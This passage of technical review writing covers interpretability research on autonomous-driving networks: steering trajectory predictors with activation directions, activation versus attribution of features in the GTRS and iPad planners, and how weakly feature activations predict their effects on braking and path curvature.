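Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, obtained finer control over three trajectory predictors, including Wayformer. They took the difference between internal representations of, for example, fast and slow agents and added multiples of it while the network ran. In one predictor, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the multiple (correlation 0.993). When they halved the recorded future speeds in the test data, the matching adjustment cut minADE from 3.27 to 1.17 metres.

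The labels on these directions are less exact than the control the directions provide. Before refinement with an autoencoder, the speed and acceleration directions were only 11.5 degrees apart, and the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction was 6.8 degrees from acceleration. Turning up "acceleration" would therefore turn up "speed" and "vehicle" almost as much.

### Active features and features that change the path

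A feature can be active without affecting the output, just as an agent can receive attention without affecting the output. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) therefore distinguishes activation from attribution in the planners GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. A feature's activation indicates what the network has detected, and its attribution estimates how much it contributed to the chosen path's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but had a negative attribution for the chosen path, which went straight.

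Motzkus and Bernhard calculate attribution with relevance propagation, so the old questions about saliency maps also apply to their analysis of features inside the network. They say that the camera heatmaps for individual features "may be deceptive", for example because a feature may represent lighting or the car's own speed, which have no location in the image. They also replaced each of the strongest candidate features with its average value and measured the effect on GTRS's scores. Features for a car ahead affected even the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to cars often stopping ahead at red lights, a correlation in the data that the planner had learned to use.

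Finally, they set three features of GTRS to zero throughout the test data. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the planner without an autoencoder, while the score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to collide or leave the road, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving. They chose the features for their influence on several scores, but did not say what the features represent or what zeroing three random features would have done. Switching to a larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. The features clearly affect the driving, but these results are weak evidence that anyone understands them.

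Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured how well a feature's activation predicts its effect on a planner. The planner uses one camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They edited images to turn green lights red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features rose or fell. Then they raised the most responsive features directly. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and the correlation between the effects of editing the images and raising the features was 0.17.

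Unedited scenes were no better a guide to the direction of a feature's effect. Across 270 features, the natural correlation with braking had the same sign as the effect of raising the feature in 56.7 per cent of cases. For path curvature, the figure was only 40.3 per cent. The single feature that best controlled braking increased it in all 64 scenes tested, but it belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving straight at high speed. Someone naming the feature from the scenes where it is most active might well call it "fast road". All these results concern single predictions, so they don't show how a car would behave if it acted on the altered paths.

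Researchers can change features and measure the result, which is one advantage features have over overlays. To explain why the van's predicted path bends around the pedestrian, an engineer could delete the pedestrian and record which features change. The engineer could then restore the pedestrian, set only those features to the values they had without the pedestrian, and rerun the remaining layers. If the path moved as it did after the deletion, those features would be enough to carry the pedestrian's effect. None of these studies ran that test on a neighbour in a trajectory predictor, and the test would still require deleting the pedestrian to establish that there was an effect to explain.
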